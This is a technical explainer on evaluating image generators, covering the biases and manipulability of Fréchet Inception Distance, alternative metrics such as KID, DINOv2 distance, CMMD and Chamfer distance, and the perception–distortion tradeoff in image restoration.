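Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID is right on average for all distributions. If images come from two sources mixed in the proportions α and 1 − α, the average of any estimate from n images is a polynomial in α. The true FID contains a square root that is not a polynomial in α, so the two can't be equal for every α.

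They proposed a different distance on the same features, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It starts from a formula for the similarity of two images with feature lists x and y:

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

where d is 2,048 for Inception features. KID combines three averages of this similarity:

KID = average k between two real images + average k between two generated images − 2 · average k between a real and a generated image

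If the two sets come from the same source, all three averages estimate the same quantity and cancel out. The program doesn't compare any image with itself, so the estimate is right on average for any number of images. Unlike an FID, a KID estimate can be slightly below zero.

For a single feature, KID equals three times the squared difference in means, plus three times the squared difference in the average of the squares, plus the squared difference in the average of the cubes. The earlier example with an FID of 0.5 has a KID of 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.75. The cubes make KID sensitive to lopsided distributions. The feature with values of 2 and −0.5, which had an FID of zero from the bell curve, has a KID of 2.25.

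The difference in bias is clear when both sets are real photographs. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should differ almost as little as two random halves of one collection. KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images from each set, while FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 from each and still falling as more images were added.

KID also has drawbacks. The number of image pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged 100 estimates from 1,000 images each. Chong and Forsyth suspect that KID's relatively high random variation has kept it from wider use. KID also does not account for which output belongs to which input, so it is no better than FID at detecting swapped faces.

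Berthet and colleagues propose another replacement, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). It projects the features of both sets onto many random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and averages the squared differences between values of equal rank. In their tests, MIND reliably separated real from generated images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000.

### Resizing and compression

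Images are resized before Inception-v3 processes them, and the resizing method can change FID by several points. When a photograph shrinks from 1,024 pixels across to 299, each new pixel replaces about 3.4 old pixels in each direction, and a sound method averages over all of them. The resizing functions in two widely used FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, blended only a few neighbouring pixels however much the image shrank. This causes aliasing, in which fine detail such as hair turns into jagged or noisy patterns.

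Parmar and colleagues shrank one set of real faces in different ways and compared each version with a properly filtered one. They also shrank faces generated by StyleGAN2 with the same methods, but always used the proper filter (bicubic, from the Python library PIL) for the real faces.

| Resizing method | FID, same real faces | PSNR, same real faces (dB) | FID, StyleGAN2 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
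| PIL bicubic | 0 | infinite | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 37.66 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 37.66 | 7.45 |
| Nearest pixel, no filter | 7.43 | 35.16 | 10.67 |

A PSNR of 37.66 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about three of the 255 brightness steps, which few viewers would notice. Yet by FID, this change moved real faces further from the originals than StyleGAN2's generated faces were from real ones. Such a mismatch in processing can easily arise when one group publishes the means and covariances of a reference set and another resizes its own outputs with different software.

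Resizing both sets of images with the same poor method hides the problem without solving it. StyleGAN2's FID fell from 2.98 to 2.75 when both sets were resized with the PyTorch method, and to 2.68 with no filter, probably because aliasing had destroyed details that differed between the sets. The choice of resizing method also changed which version of a partly trained model had the best FID.

File format also affects FID. Saving 256×256 images of real faces as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in PIL, gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals. The effect was stronger for smaller images. When the reference set was church photographs already stored as JPEGs, compressing the generated churches lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48, even though compression only removed information. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that standardizes the resizing method, and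 they advise storing images as PNGs, which are lossless. The same precautions apply to KID, which uses the same resized images.

### The choice of reference set

FID depends as much on the real images as on the generated ones. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as their reference. This is convenient, but a model that copied its training images would get an excellent score. Bińkowski and colleagues used separate test images for CIFAR-10.

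In face super-resolution, researchers can use FID to compare the restored faces with the original photographs or with a separate collection. The originals show the same people in the same poses, so the score mostly reflects the restoration. A separate collection may differ in age, lighting or background, and those differences raise the FID even if every face is restored perfectly.

The reference images should also be varied. Nishankar and colleagues use a dataset of 38,781 brain scan slices from 1,251 patients. Slices from one patient resemble each other, so a reference set drawn from a few patients would represent those patients more than brains in general. To avoid this, they pick slices from each patient in turn.

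For these reasons, no FID value is good or bad in itself. When Bińkowski and colleagues scored real test images as if a model had generated them, the FID was 2.25 for celebrity faces, 2.49 for bedrooms and 6.11 for CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test images. A generator with an FID of 6 would therefore score about as well as real images on CIFAR-10, but clearly worse than real images on celebrity faces.

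Chou and colleagues describe a user who checks a downloaded model by comparing its FID with the publisher's figure. If the publisher used 50,000 images and the user generates only 10,000, the averages measured by Chen and colleagues suggest that the user's FID will be about 3 points higher, even if the model is unaltered. A different resizing method could add another 4 points.

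## Can FID improve while the images get worse?

Even with enough images, matched resizing and a lossless file format, FID can fall while the images get worse. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a case in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. They took an image generator with an FID of 3.31 and trained it further, very aggressively, to improve FID and the Inception Score. Its FID fell to 2.09, normally a solid improvement, but the new images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours.

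The trouble can come from the Inception features, from reducing those features to means and covariances, or from the choice of real images.

### What Inception features respond to

Inception-v3 learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs. It computes its scores for those categories from the features FID uses, with only one simple calculation. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, investigated how this affects FID for pictures of other things. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced which parts of the added image most influenced FID.

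In FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the most influential areas were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the network responds to objects that have categories, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet categories, the influential areas covered the animal much better.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, searched for the selection weights that gave the lowest FID, and drew 50,000 faces using those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. A real improvement of that size should also show up with other networks, but the Fréchet distance between CLIP features fell by only 4.3%, from 2.76 to 2.64. Faces with the largest and smallest weights had visible flaws about equally often. KID was just as misleading as FID because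 it uses the same features.

Something similar can happen by accident. A GAN trains its image generator against a second network, the discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses a network already trained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared this GAN's faces with those of a StyleGAN2 model that had a similar FID. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and their CLIP-feature distance was much higher. Training against that discriminator probably led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details, which lower FID whether or not the face looks right.

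Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgement. They tested 41 generators on four image collections and gathered 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who saw one picture at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. They rated a generator as more realistic the more often participants mistook its pictures for real ones.

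Stein and colleagues found that diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom photographs, and about equally often on faces. Yet GANs often had better FID. Differences in the variety of the generated images did not explain this mismatch. KID and other distances based on Inception features ranked the generators almost identically to FID, so changing the formula alone would not have fixed the problem. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing the Inception features with features from DINOv2, a network trained on photographs without category labels.

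The same disagreement occurs with newer generators. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew 100,000 images from each of many ImageNet generators. Drifting-L had a better FID than iMF-XL/2, 1.24 against 1.48, and repeated runs varied by only about 0.01, so the difference was not due to chance. With DINOv2 features, however, iMF-XL/2 did clearly better, with a Fréchet distance of 138.65 against 213.14 for Drifting-L.

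Vashist and colleagues also compared the two models using Chamfer distance, which has two parts:

- **Fidelity** is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one.
- **Coverage** is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one.

If two real images have values 0 and 10 on some feature and two generated images both have value 1, fidelity is 1 and coverage is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The generated images are realistic but miss half of the real ones. Lower is better for both, and Drifting-L was worse on both, at 68.96 against 61.67 for fidelity and 57.05 against 54.47 for coverage.

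These Chamfer distances also used DINOv2 features, so they are not independent evidence. But Yang and colleagues scored the same two models with six networks, and Drifting-L scored better than the other model on Inception features and worse on the other five. No one collected human ratings for this pair, but five differently trained networks agree, so the Inception ranking is probably wrong.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

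The second problem is that FID uses only the means and covariances of the features, so better features would not solve it. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) started with 512 images of random noise, each 64×64 pixels, and gradually adjusted the pixels until the images' Inception features had nearly the same means and covariances as those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is lower (better) than the 58.6 for real photographs outside the reference set. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

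The small sets made all these values high and also favored the noise. The computer fitted the noise to the same photographs used for scoring, while the other real photographs differed from them by chance. Against a new reference set, the noise would probably no longer score better than real photographs, though it would still score far better than it should.

Another of Chen's tests avoids this objection. It used artificial lists of features instead of images. The lists fell into two clusters, but the distribution they came from had the same means and covariances as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 lists in each set, the FID was 2.00 between artificial and real features and 1.99 between two sets of real features. Because the means and covariances match, a larger sample does not reveal the difference.

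KID did not separate the noise images from the real photographs either, since its value was essentially zero for both. Chen's own measure, ZID, did separate them, scoring 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the photographs. ZID measures how similar the images within each set are to one another, and tests whether that pattern would be unusual if the two sets were shuffled together.

### Training a generator on FID

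In practice, developers who work towards a lower FID may match the feature means and covariances of real images more closely without improving the pictures as much. Yang and colleagues tested this by using the Fréchet distance itself as the training goal.

The obstacle was that a reliable FID takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles only about a thousand. When Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance using only the 1,024 images in each step, the generator's FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. When they instead kept running averages of the means and covariances over many steps, FID fell to 0.81. A set of 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set has an FID of 1.68 against the training set, so by this measure the generated images resembled the training set more closely than real photographs did.

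Yang and colleagues also ran a human preference study, with 17 participants and 2,929 valid votes. Voters saw two unlabelled grids of nine pictures from the same category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called a tie. The retrained generators in this study had learned from the Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 networks at once. Voters preferred their images to those from the original generators, so the retraining had improved the images. But voters still preferred real photographs to images from even the generator that did best against them, which had an FID of 0.77.

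That generator had almost no room left to improve its FID. Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 0.43 with 100,000 images, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.77 with 50,000. Extrapolating from these two values to an unlimited number of images gives about 0.09 (2 × 0.43 − 0.77). This is a rough estimate because the two groups may have used slightly different programs, but it suggests that people saw differences that FID barely measured.

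Training on Inception features alone had less predictable results. Vashist and colleagues tested two generators before and after retraining:

| Generator | Training | FID | DINOv2 distance | Chamfer fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | Original | 1.97 | 111.19 | 59.89 |
| pMF-H | Inception only | 0.39 | 68.44 | 57.52 |
| pMF-H | Three networks | 0.43 | 35.88 | 52.02 |
| JiT-H | Original | 1.65 | 79.93 | 56.58 |
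| JiT-H | Inception only | 0.39 | 124.22 | 61.71 |
| JiT-H | Three networks | 0.43 | 51.90 | 52.75 |

Lower is better in every column. Inception-only training improved pMF-H on all three measures. It cut JiT-H's FID by three quarters but made the other two measures worse. Training was harder for JiT-H because it also converted the model from a many-step generator into a single-step one. The two Inception-only versions have the same FID, but one has nearly twice the DINOv2 distance of the other. For both models, training on three networks gave a slightly worse FID than training on Inception alone, but much better results on DINOv2 features, which the training did not use.

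### How the reference set changes the result

FID can also get worse as the individual pictures improve. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, traced this partly to the real images that FID uses for comparison. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the pictures, as measured by ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences.

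They repeated the test with six reference sets, generating one image for each real one. With more steps, FID improved on the two sets of faces but got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K, which contain everyday scenes. The result on MJHQ-30K was in between.

Lee and Pak describe the features of each reference set by their density, which is how close each image lies to its neighbours, and their effective rank, which is how many directions the features spread over. The face collections are dense and spread over fewer directions. In their statistical model, density accounts for about 71% of the variation in how FID responds to extra steps, and effective rank for about 66%.

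These percentages are rough because there are only six reference sets. Density also doesn't order the mixed collections correctly. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO, but its FID trend was closer to that of the faces. The evidence supports a broad contrast between faces and mixed scenes better than it supports a precise law.

Precision and recall may explain this. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. On FFHQ, precision alone accounted for 99% of the variation in FID, and recall alone for 67%. On Flickr30K, the figures were 31% and 85%. A generator that makes better but less varied images may therefore improve its FID on faces and worsen it on everyday scenes.

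The second result may not be an error. FID is meant to penalize a loss of variety, and a generator that produces excellent pictures of only a few scenes has a defect. It is a mistake, though, to treat a higher FID as proof that the individual pictures look worse.

### What the replacements fix

The simplest replacement for FID keeps the Fréchet formula but changes the network. Stein and colleagues' **DINOv2 distance** replaces the Inception features they criticized, but still reduces the new features to means and covariances. In a test with the older DINO network, Chen drew artificial features from a Gaussian fitted to the reference set, and they scored 33.9, better than the 76.5 for real CIFAR-10 images (lower is better). The score also still depends on which real images are in the reference set. When Lee and Pak switched to DINOv2, density and effective rank accounted for even more of the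 variation between reference sets, at 83% and 84%.

**CMMD** changes both the features and the formula. It averages similarities between images as KID does, but uses CLIP embeddings and a different similarity:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

where σ, the bandwidth, is 10. Nishankar and colleagues list its advantages over FID: it does not assume bell curves, its estimate is right on average for any sample size, and it needs fewer images. They also caution that CLIP learned from natural images, which makes it a doubtful choice for brain scans. CMMD inherits whatever else CLIP overlooks.

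In principle, this similarity can detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings. In practice, the bandwidth limits it. If the embeddings have length 1, as is common with CLIP, the squared distance between two of them is at most 4, so k is always between 0.98 and 1. Over such a narrow range, the curve is almost a straight line, and CMMD comes out close to

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² / 100

This is the first term of the Fréchet formula, divided by 100, so two sets with the same average embedding but different amounts of variety would get a CMMD close to zero.

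**Several networks together** make it harder for one network's quirks to decide the result. For each of six networks, Yang and colleagues divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of ImageNet's validation photographs:

ratio = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training)

They then average the ratios from the six networks (Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP), so real validation photographs score exactly 1. In the stress test with the unnatural colours, this average rose from 13.70 to 50.66 while FID fell. The retrained generator that lost to real photographs in the human study scored 1.89, which matches the votes better than its FID does.

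All six distances still depend on means and covariances, and averaging them gives some networks more influence than others. In the stress test, the original generator's ratios were about 2 each for Inception and ConvNeXt-v2, 10 for DINOv2, 14 for MAE, 23 for CLIP and 31 for SigLIP2. CLIP and SigLIP2 made up two thirds of the total, and even a large improvement on Inception features would hardly change the average.

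Publishing the separate ratios therefore helps, as *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) does. An existing generator, BAR-L, beats the largest FeaTok model on Inception (0.61 against 1.09) and narrowly on ConvNeXt-v2, but does worse on the other four networks. The averages are 4.11 for BAR-L and 3.08 for FeaTok. FeaTok learned to reproduce features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This may have helped it on the DINOv2 ratio, but less easily explains its lead on MAE, which learned in a different way.

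The same overlap can affect any of these scores. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports both DINOv2 distance and CMMD for several generators. One of them, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent check for it. The paper's method had the lowest DINOv2 distance in all nine comparisons, but two rival methods had a lower CMMD on COCO pictures from SeFi-Image.

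**Chamfer distance** shows whether a generator lacks realism or variety, and it doesn't use means or covariances. It can also reverse a ranking by DINOv2 distance. Vashist and colleagues found that the generator Priming-L beat DiT-XL/2 on DINOv2 distance (88.12 against 108.55) but had worse Chamfer fidelity (60.66 against 58.00). The two generators had similar coverage (54.09 against 53.91).

Chamfer distance still depends on the chosen features and the number of images. Coverage improves when a generator supplies more images. When Vashist and colleagues used real photographs in place of generated ones, the distance fell from 10.57 with 10,000 photographs to 9.56 with 50,000. As with FID, a generator can also score well by copying the reference images.

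### When FID is still informative

FID is still useful. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who did much to expose its faults, write that large values indicate failed training quite reliably and that FID is dependable for following the progress of a single training run. When developers adjust the settings of one model, a lower FID generally means better pictures, though this judgement rests on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, not on a controlled experiment. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues see the main danger in comparing different designs or training methods.

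Vashist and colleagues' results support this view. Increasing the number of steps in DiT-XL/2 from 50 to 125 and then 250 lowered FID from 3.36 to 2.07 and then 1.92, and the DINOv2 distance fell each time too. The two metrics also ranked four sizes of iMF, the family that includes iMF-XL/2, in the same order. The disagreements arose between families. But Lee and Pak also varied the number of steps in a single model, and on COCO the FID moved in the wrong direction. Keeping the model and procedure fixed removes many sources of error, but a small change in FID may still not have the expected meaning.

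### Comparing a backdoored model with its clean version

A backdoored model and its clean version usually have the same design and much the same training data, and researchers can score both against the same real images. This is close to where FID works best. Inception's bias toward certain objects will affect both scores in similar ways, so a large gap in FID, like the one between two merged models in *DiffSafeMerge*, is good evidence of damage.

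A small FID gap is harder to interpret, because FID can miss damage that matters. If a backdoored face model draws slightly misshapen eyes, the Inception features may change less than they would for different collars or backgrounds. A DINOv2 distance is a useful second check for such defects. If the backdoored model makes sharper but less varied pictures than the clean one, its FID may go up or down depending on the reference set. Separate scores for fidelity and coverage are useful in that case.

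FID is especially likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the clean model's pictures, and a value of 3 in the backdoor target. A model that returned the target for every clean input would have an FID of 3² + 1² = 10 from the clean model on this feature. If it returned the target for only 1% of clean inputs, the mean would shift to 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 1.04, for an FID of about 0.002. Users would notice these failures, but the FID would be thousands of times smaller than in the first case. Researchers can find such failures by comparing each clean output with the target.

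The user described by Chou and colleagues is in a weaker position, with only the publisher's FID for comparison. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that a publisher can train a model to have an excellent FID, so a matching value does not mean that the pictures are as good as the FID implies.

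## Why can FID and PSNR move in opposite directions?

A model that enlarges images can raise its PSNR by leaving out details it can't place reliably, but its outputs then look less like real photographs, so its FID gets worse. Better networks and more data would not remove this conflict, because the small input image does not contain enough information to determine the large one.

### The average of many sharp images

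Suppose a dark strand of hair crosses a bright background. The small input shows that the strand runs through one of two neighbouring pixels, but not which. With 0 for dark and 1 for bright, the original is equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0). A model that picks one of these at random has an MSE of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. A model that always returns two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), has an MSE of 0.25. Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by 3 decibels, so the grey output scores higher than the sharp strand, although no original contains two grey pixels there.

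For a whole image, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all the originals that could have produced the input, weighted by their probabilities. If those originals are sharp but have details in different places, their average is blurry.

Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). They combined 100 small black-and-white pictures into one image, added noise, and computed the posterior mean. The resulting digits were blurry and had shades of grey that the originals lacked.

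They also tried returning the single most probable original, which avoids averaging. One in eleven of their pictures was the same blank image, whereas each digit picture had a probability of only 1 in 59,400. As the noise increased, this rule returned more and more blanks. Every output was a valid picture, but far too many were blank, so sharp outputs can still have the wrong distribution.

### The perception–distortion function

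Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between each output and its own ground truth, and perceptual quality as the closeness of the distribution of outputs to that of real images. The second definition comes from tests in which people guess whether a picture is real. If real and restored pictures are equally common, an ideal observer guesses correctly with probability

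½ + ½ · d_TV

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With identical distributions, the observer can do no better than toss a coin.

The perception–distortion function P(D) is the smallest distance between the two distributions that any method can reach with a distortion of at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

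Here X is the original and X̂ is the output, p_X and p_X̂ are their distributions, d is a distance between distributions, Δ is a paired measure such as squared error, and E is the average. The minimum is over all methods that receive only the degraded image. No method can reach a point below the resulting curve, which is also called the frontier.

P(D) never rises as D grows. Every method that meets a lower limit on distortion also meets a higher one, so raising the limit can't increase the smallest available distance.

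The curve is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never runs below it. Suppose a method tosses a coin for each image to choose between the best methods at two levels of distortion. Its distortion is halfway between the two levels, and its outputs are an even mixture of the two distributions. For most common distances, and for FID, this mixture is no further from the real images than the average of the two methods' distances. The coin-toss method therefore lies on or below the midpoint of the line, and the best method at that distortion is at least as good.

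Because the tradeoff between accuracy and realism is convex, a small gain in either one greatly reduces the other when the first is already near its limit, which is the lowest possible distortion for accuracy and perfect realism for realism.

A curve that never rises could still be flat, and then there would be no conflict. Blau and Michaeli consider this case separately, for tasks where several originals fit the same input. If a single method has the lowest distortion, its outputs may happen to have the right distribution, but an arbitrarily small change in the images or their degradation can make that distribution wrong. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one has the wrong distribution. So no paired score can guarantee realism across tasks, although a particular task may be an exception. Replacing PSNR with SSIM or a more sophisticated paired score doesn't remove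 the tradeoff, though Blau and Michaeli found it milder for measures that capture what a picture shows.

They also proved that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible MSE. The proof uses posterior sampling, which returns one random original from those that fit the input, chosen according to their probabilities. Over many inputs, these samples have the same distribution as real images. For any one input, the true original and the sample are independent draws from the same set of candidates. If the candidates have variance v, the posterior mean has an average squared error of v, while two independent draws have an average squared difference of v + v = 2v. Perfect perceptual quality therefore need not lower PSNR by more than about 3 decibels.

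This limit applies to ideal methods, and a real network may lose much more. Perfect perceptual quality is also a weak requirement on its own, because a program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would meet it.

### A worked case with one number

Suppose an image is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives y = x + n, where n is independent noise from the same bell curve, so y has variance 2. For a given y, the possible values of x follow a bell curve with mean y/2 and variance 0.5.

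The posterior mean, y/2, has the lowest possible MSE, 0.5. But its variance is 2/4 = 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.707, compared with 1 for the originals. With one feature, the formula behind FID gives a squared Fréchet distance of (1 − 0.707)² ≈ 0.086.

Posterior sampling adds fresh noise with variance 0.5 to y/2. The output then has variance 1 and a distance of zero, but its MSE is 1.

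A third method scales the posterior mean up to y/√2, which also has variance 1 and a distance of zero. The error of any output a · y is (a − 1)x + a · n, so its MSE is (1 − a)² + a², which is 0.586 for a = 0.707.

| Output | MSE | Squared distance | PSNR loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, y/2 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Halfway between y/2 and y/√2 | 0.521 | 0.021 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled estimate, y/√2 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.7 |
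| Posterior sample | 1.000 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Input returned unchanged, y | 1.000 | 0.172 | 3.0 |
| Random number that ignores y | 2.000 | 0 | 6.0 |

Perfect realism lowers PSNR by only 0.7 decibels here if the model rescales its estimate. Rescaling and sampling both restore the missing variance, but sampling does so with noise unrelated to the original. The loss is larger for the hair strand. The input doesn't show which pixel is dark, so there is no signal to amplify, and any perfectly realistic output has twice the lowest possible MSE.

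### The formula for the whole curve

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for MSE and the Wasserstein-2 distance. The square of this distance is the smallest average squared movement that turns one distribution into another, which for bell curves is the squared Fréchet distance. The lowest MSE at a distance of P is

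D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*

where D* is the MSE of the posterior mean and P* is its distance from the real images.

The formula follows from splitting any method's MSE into D* plus the average squared difference between its output and the posterior mean. To reduce the distance from P* to P, the outputs must move away from the posterior mean by at least P* − P, and the square of that movement adds to the MSE.

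In the worked case, D* is 0.5 and P* is 0.293. Setting P to zero gives 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586, which is the MSE of the rescaled estimate, so no perfectly realistic method can have a lower MSE. Halving P from 0.293 removes three quarters of the squared distance and adds a quarter of the extra MSE. Freirich and colleagues also proved that mixing the posterior mean with the best perfectly realistic output, pixel by pixel, reaches every point on the curve.

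Posterior sampling reaches the curve when each independent component of the image is either fully recoverable from the input or not recoverable at all. Freirich and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, so a sampler can usually gain PSNR without losing realism. In lossy compression, realism can require a larger increase in MSE. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a setting in which perfect realism requires exactly twice the lowest MSE.

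FID computes a squared Fréchet distance on Inception features, while PSNR compares pixels, so a change in decibels can't be converted into a change in FID. Blur affects both metrics because Inception features respond to edges and texture, but the size of each effect has to be measured.

### SR3 and a regression model

FID and PSNR moved in opposite directions when *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021) compared SR3, an early diffusion model for super-resolution, with a regression model of the same architecture. The regression model was trained to minimize MSE and produced its output in a single step. Both models enlarged ImageNet photographs from 64×64 to 256×256 pixels.

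| Images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression model | 27.9 | 0.801 | 15.2 |
| SR3 | 26.4 | 0.762 | 5.2 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 1.9 |

SR3's PSNR was 1.5 decibels lower than the regression model's, which means about 41% more squared error, but SR3 closed roughly three quarters of the FID gap between the regression model and real photographs. The regression model's pictures were faithful but blurry.

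The contrast is probably wider because the researchers selected each model using the score on which it did better. They chose the version of the regression model with the highest PSNR on separate test images, and they chose SR3's noise settings by FID.

In a second test, which enlarged faces from 16×16 to 128×128, SR3's PSNR was 23.04 decibels and the regression model's was 23.96. The researchers then shrank the outputs back to 16×16 and compared them with the inputs. The MSEs were almost equal, at 0.0000268 for SR3 and 0.0000271 for the regression model. Both models' outputs were consistent with the inputs, so the gap in PSNR came from details that the inputs didn't determine.

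### One model with several settings

When two models are compared, some other difference between them may explain the scores. Newer studies avoid this by changing one setting of a single model. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained a network that moves a noisy image towards the distribution of clean ones. A setting t controls how far ahead along that path the network predicts. At the lowest value of t, the network estimates the posterior mean. At the highest, t = 1, its outputs should follow the distribution of real images.

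For Gaussian distributions with equal variance in every direction, they proved that varying this setting follows the frontier exactly. In the worked case, increasing t from 0.5 to 1 changes the output from y/2 to y/√2. At t = 0.75, their formula gives an output of about 0.618y, with an MSE of 0.528 and a squared distance of 0.016. These two values form a point on the frontier.

Real photographs don't follow bell curves, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested the method on animal faces at 256×256 pixels. Each pair of values below compares the lowest setting with the highest.

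| Task | PSNR (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Remove motion blur | 25.40 → 23.31 | 20.37 → 14.04 |
| Remove Gaussian blur | 25.14 → 23.41 | 25.67 → 11.09 |
| Fill in 90% missing pixels | 24.99 → 23.23 | 13.49 → 9.11 |
| Fill in a missing square | 28.33 → 26.40 | 13.79 → 7.61 |
| Repair heavy JPEG compression | 26.79 → 25.52 | 20.33 → 12.84 |

Both scores fell in every task, so PSNR got worse and FID got better. The FIDs come from small test sets, so the individual values are unreliable, but the direction is consistent. In a separate run on 200 images with Gaussian blur, KID also improved, from 0.0094 to 0.0017 at an intermediate setting. The proof for Gaussian distributions doesn't carry over to these tasks, where the program alternates between the network and a step that pulls the image back towards the input. For the missing-square task, the curve became irregular near the highest setting.

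The number of denoising steps can have a similar effect. The model in *DiracDiffusion* (Fabian, Tinaz and Soltanolkotabi, 2023) added detail gradually, so stopping early gave better distortion scores and running to the end gave better perceptual quality. The output of the super-resolution model in *Fast, faithful and photorealistic diffusion-based image super-resolution with enhanced Flow Map models* (2026) was closest to the original with one step. With two or four steps, its output scored better on metrics that rate an image without comparing it to an original. But the extra steps also made some textures shiny or glassy and sharpened backgrounds that should have been out of focus, so those metrics can overstate the gain in realism.

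*HazeMatching* (2025), which removes haze from microscope images, shows that extra steps don't always improve one score while worsening another. As the number of steps rose from 2 to 5 to 100, PSNR fell from 36.73 decibels to 36.24 and then to 35.55. LPIPS, which compares the neural-network features of an output and its original (lower is better), rose from 0.142 to 0.194 and then fell to 0.111, so both scores got worse between 2 and 5 steps. LPIPS is a paired score, so it measures distortion in Blau and Michaeli's terms, though many papers list it under perceptual quality.

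Comparisons of a backdoored diffusion model, such as the one in *MixBridge*, with its clean version should therefore use the same number of steps for both. Otherwise, PSNR and FID may move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

### When both scores can improve

The tradeoff applies only on the frontier, where neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. In the worked case, returning the noisy input unchanged is off the frontier. It gives an MSE of 1 and a squared distance of 0.172, and dividing that input by two halves both.

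Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods using six paired scores and NIQE, which rates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to an original. No method combined very low distortion with a very good NIQE score. Among the methods closest to that combination, better NIQE scores came with worse distortion, but among methods further from it, the two could improve together.

Progress in super-resolution often takes this second form. *Fast Image Super-Resolution via Consistency Rectified Flow* (2026) presents FlowSR, a one-step model. FlowSR matched or beat the older diffusion models SeeSR and PASD on scores that need no original image, and had better PSNR and LPIPS, so the older models were not on the frontier for those scores.

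Freirich and colleagues combined existing networks without training a new one. They mixed the outputs of EDSR, which has low MSE, with those of ESRGAN, a GAN that makes sharper pictures. One mixture had almost the same root mean squared error as a version of SRGAN, a third network (18.15 and 18.09), but a lower Fréchet distance between small patches of its outputs and of real images.

Changing the same setting can improve one score and worsen the other in one task, but improve both in another. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zilberstein et al., 2026) tests its method, MAP-RPS, which makes a first estimate, adds noise to it and then samples. On blurred images, adding more noise cut FID from 41.80 to 26.80 but slightly raised the root mean squared error, from 15.36 to 15.86. On images with missing pixels, it cut FID from 55.52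 to 27.33 and also lowered the error, from 21.44 to 18.77. These tests used only 50 images, which is few for FID, but the drop in error on the second task does not depend on FID.

### Other causes of disagreement

A uniform colour or brightness shift can look much like the tradeoff. Suppose a model's errors average zero and its MSE is 0.001, for a PSNR of 30 decibels. If a processing mistake adds 0.03 to every pixel, the MSE rises by 0.03² to 0.0019 and the PSNR falls to 27.2. That loss of 2.8 decibels is close to the theoretical loss for perfect realism, but the shift makes the images no more realistic. FID may change little, since the shapes and textures are the same.

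Software that places the pixel grid slightly differently has a similar effect, because it moves every output by a fraction of a pixel.
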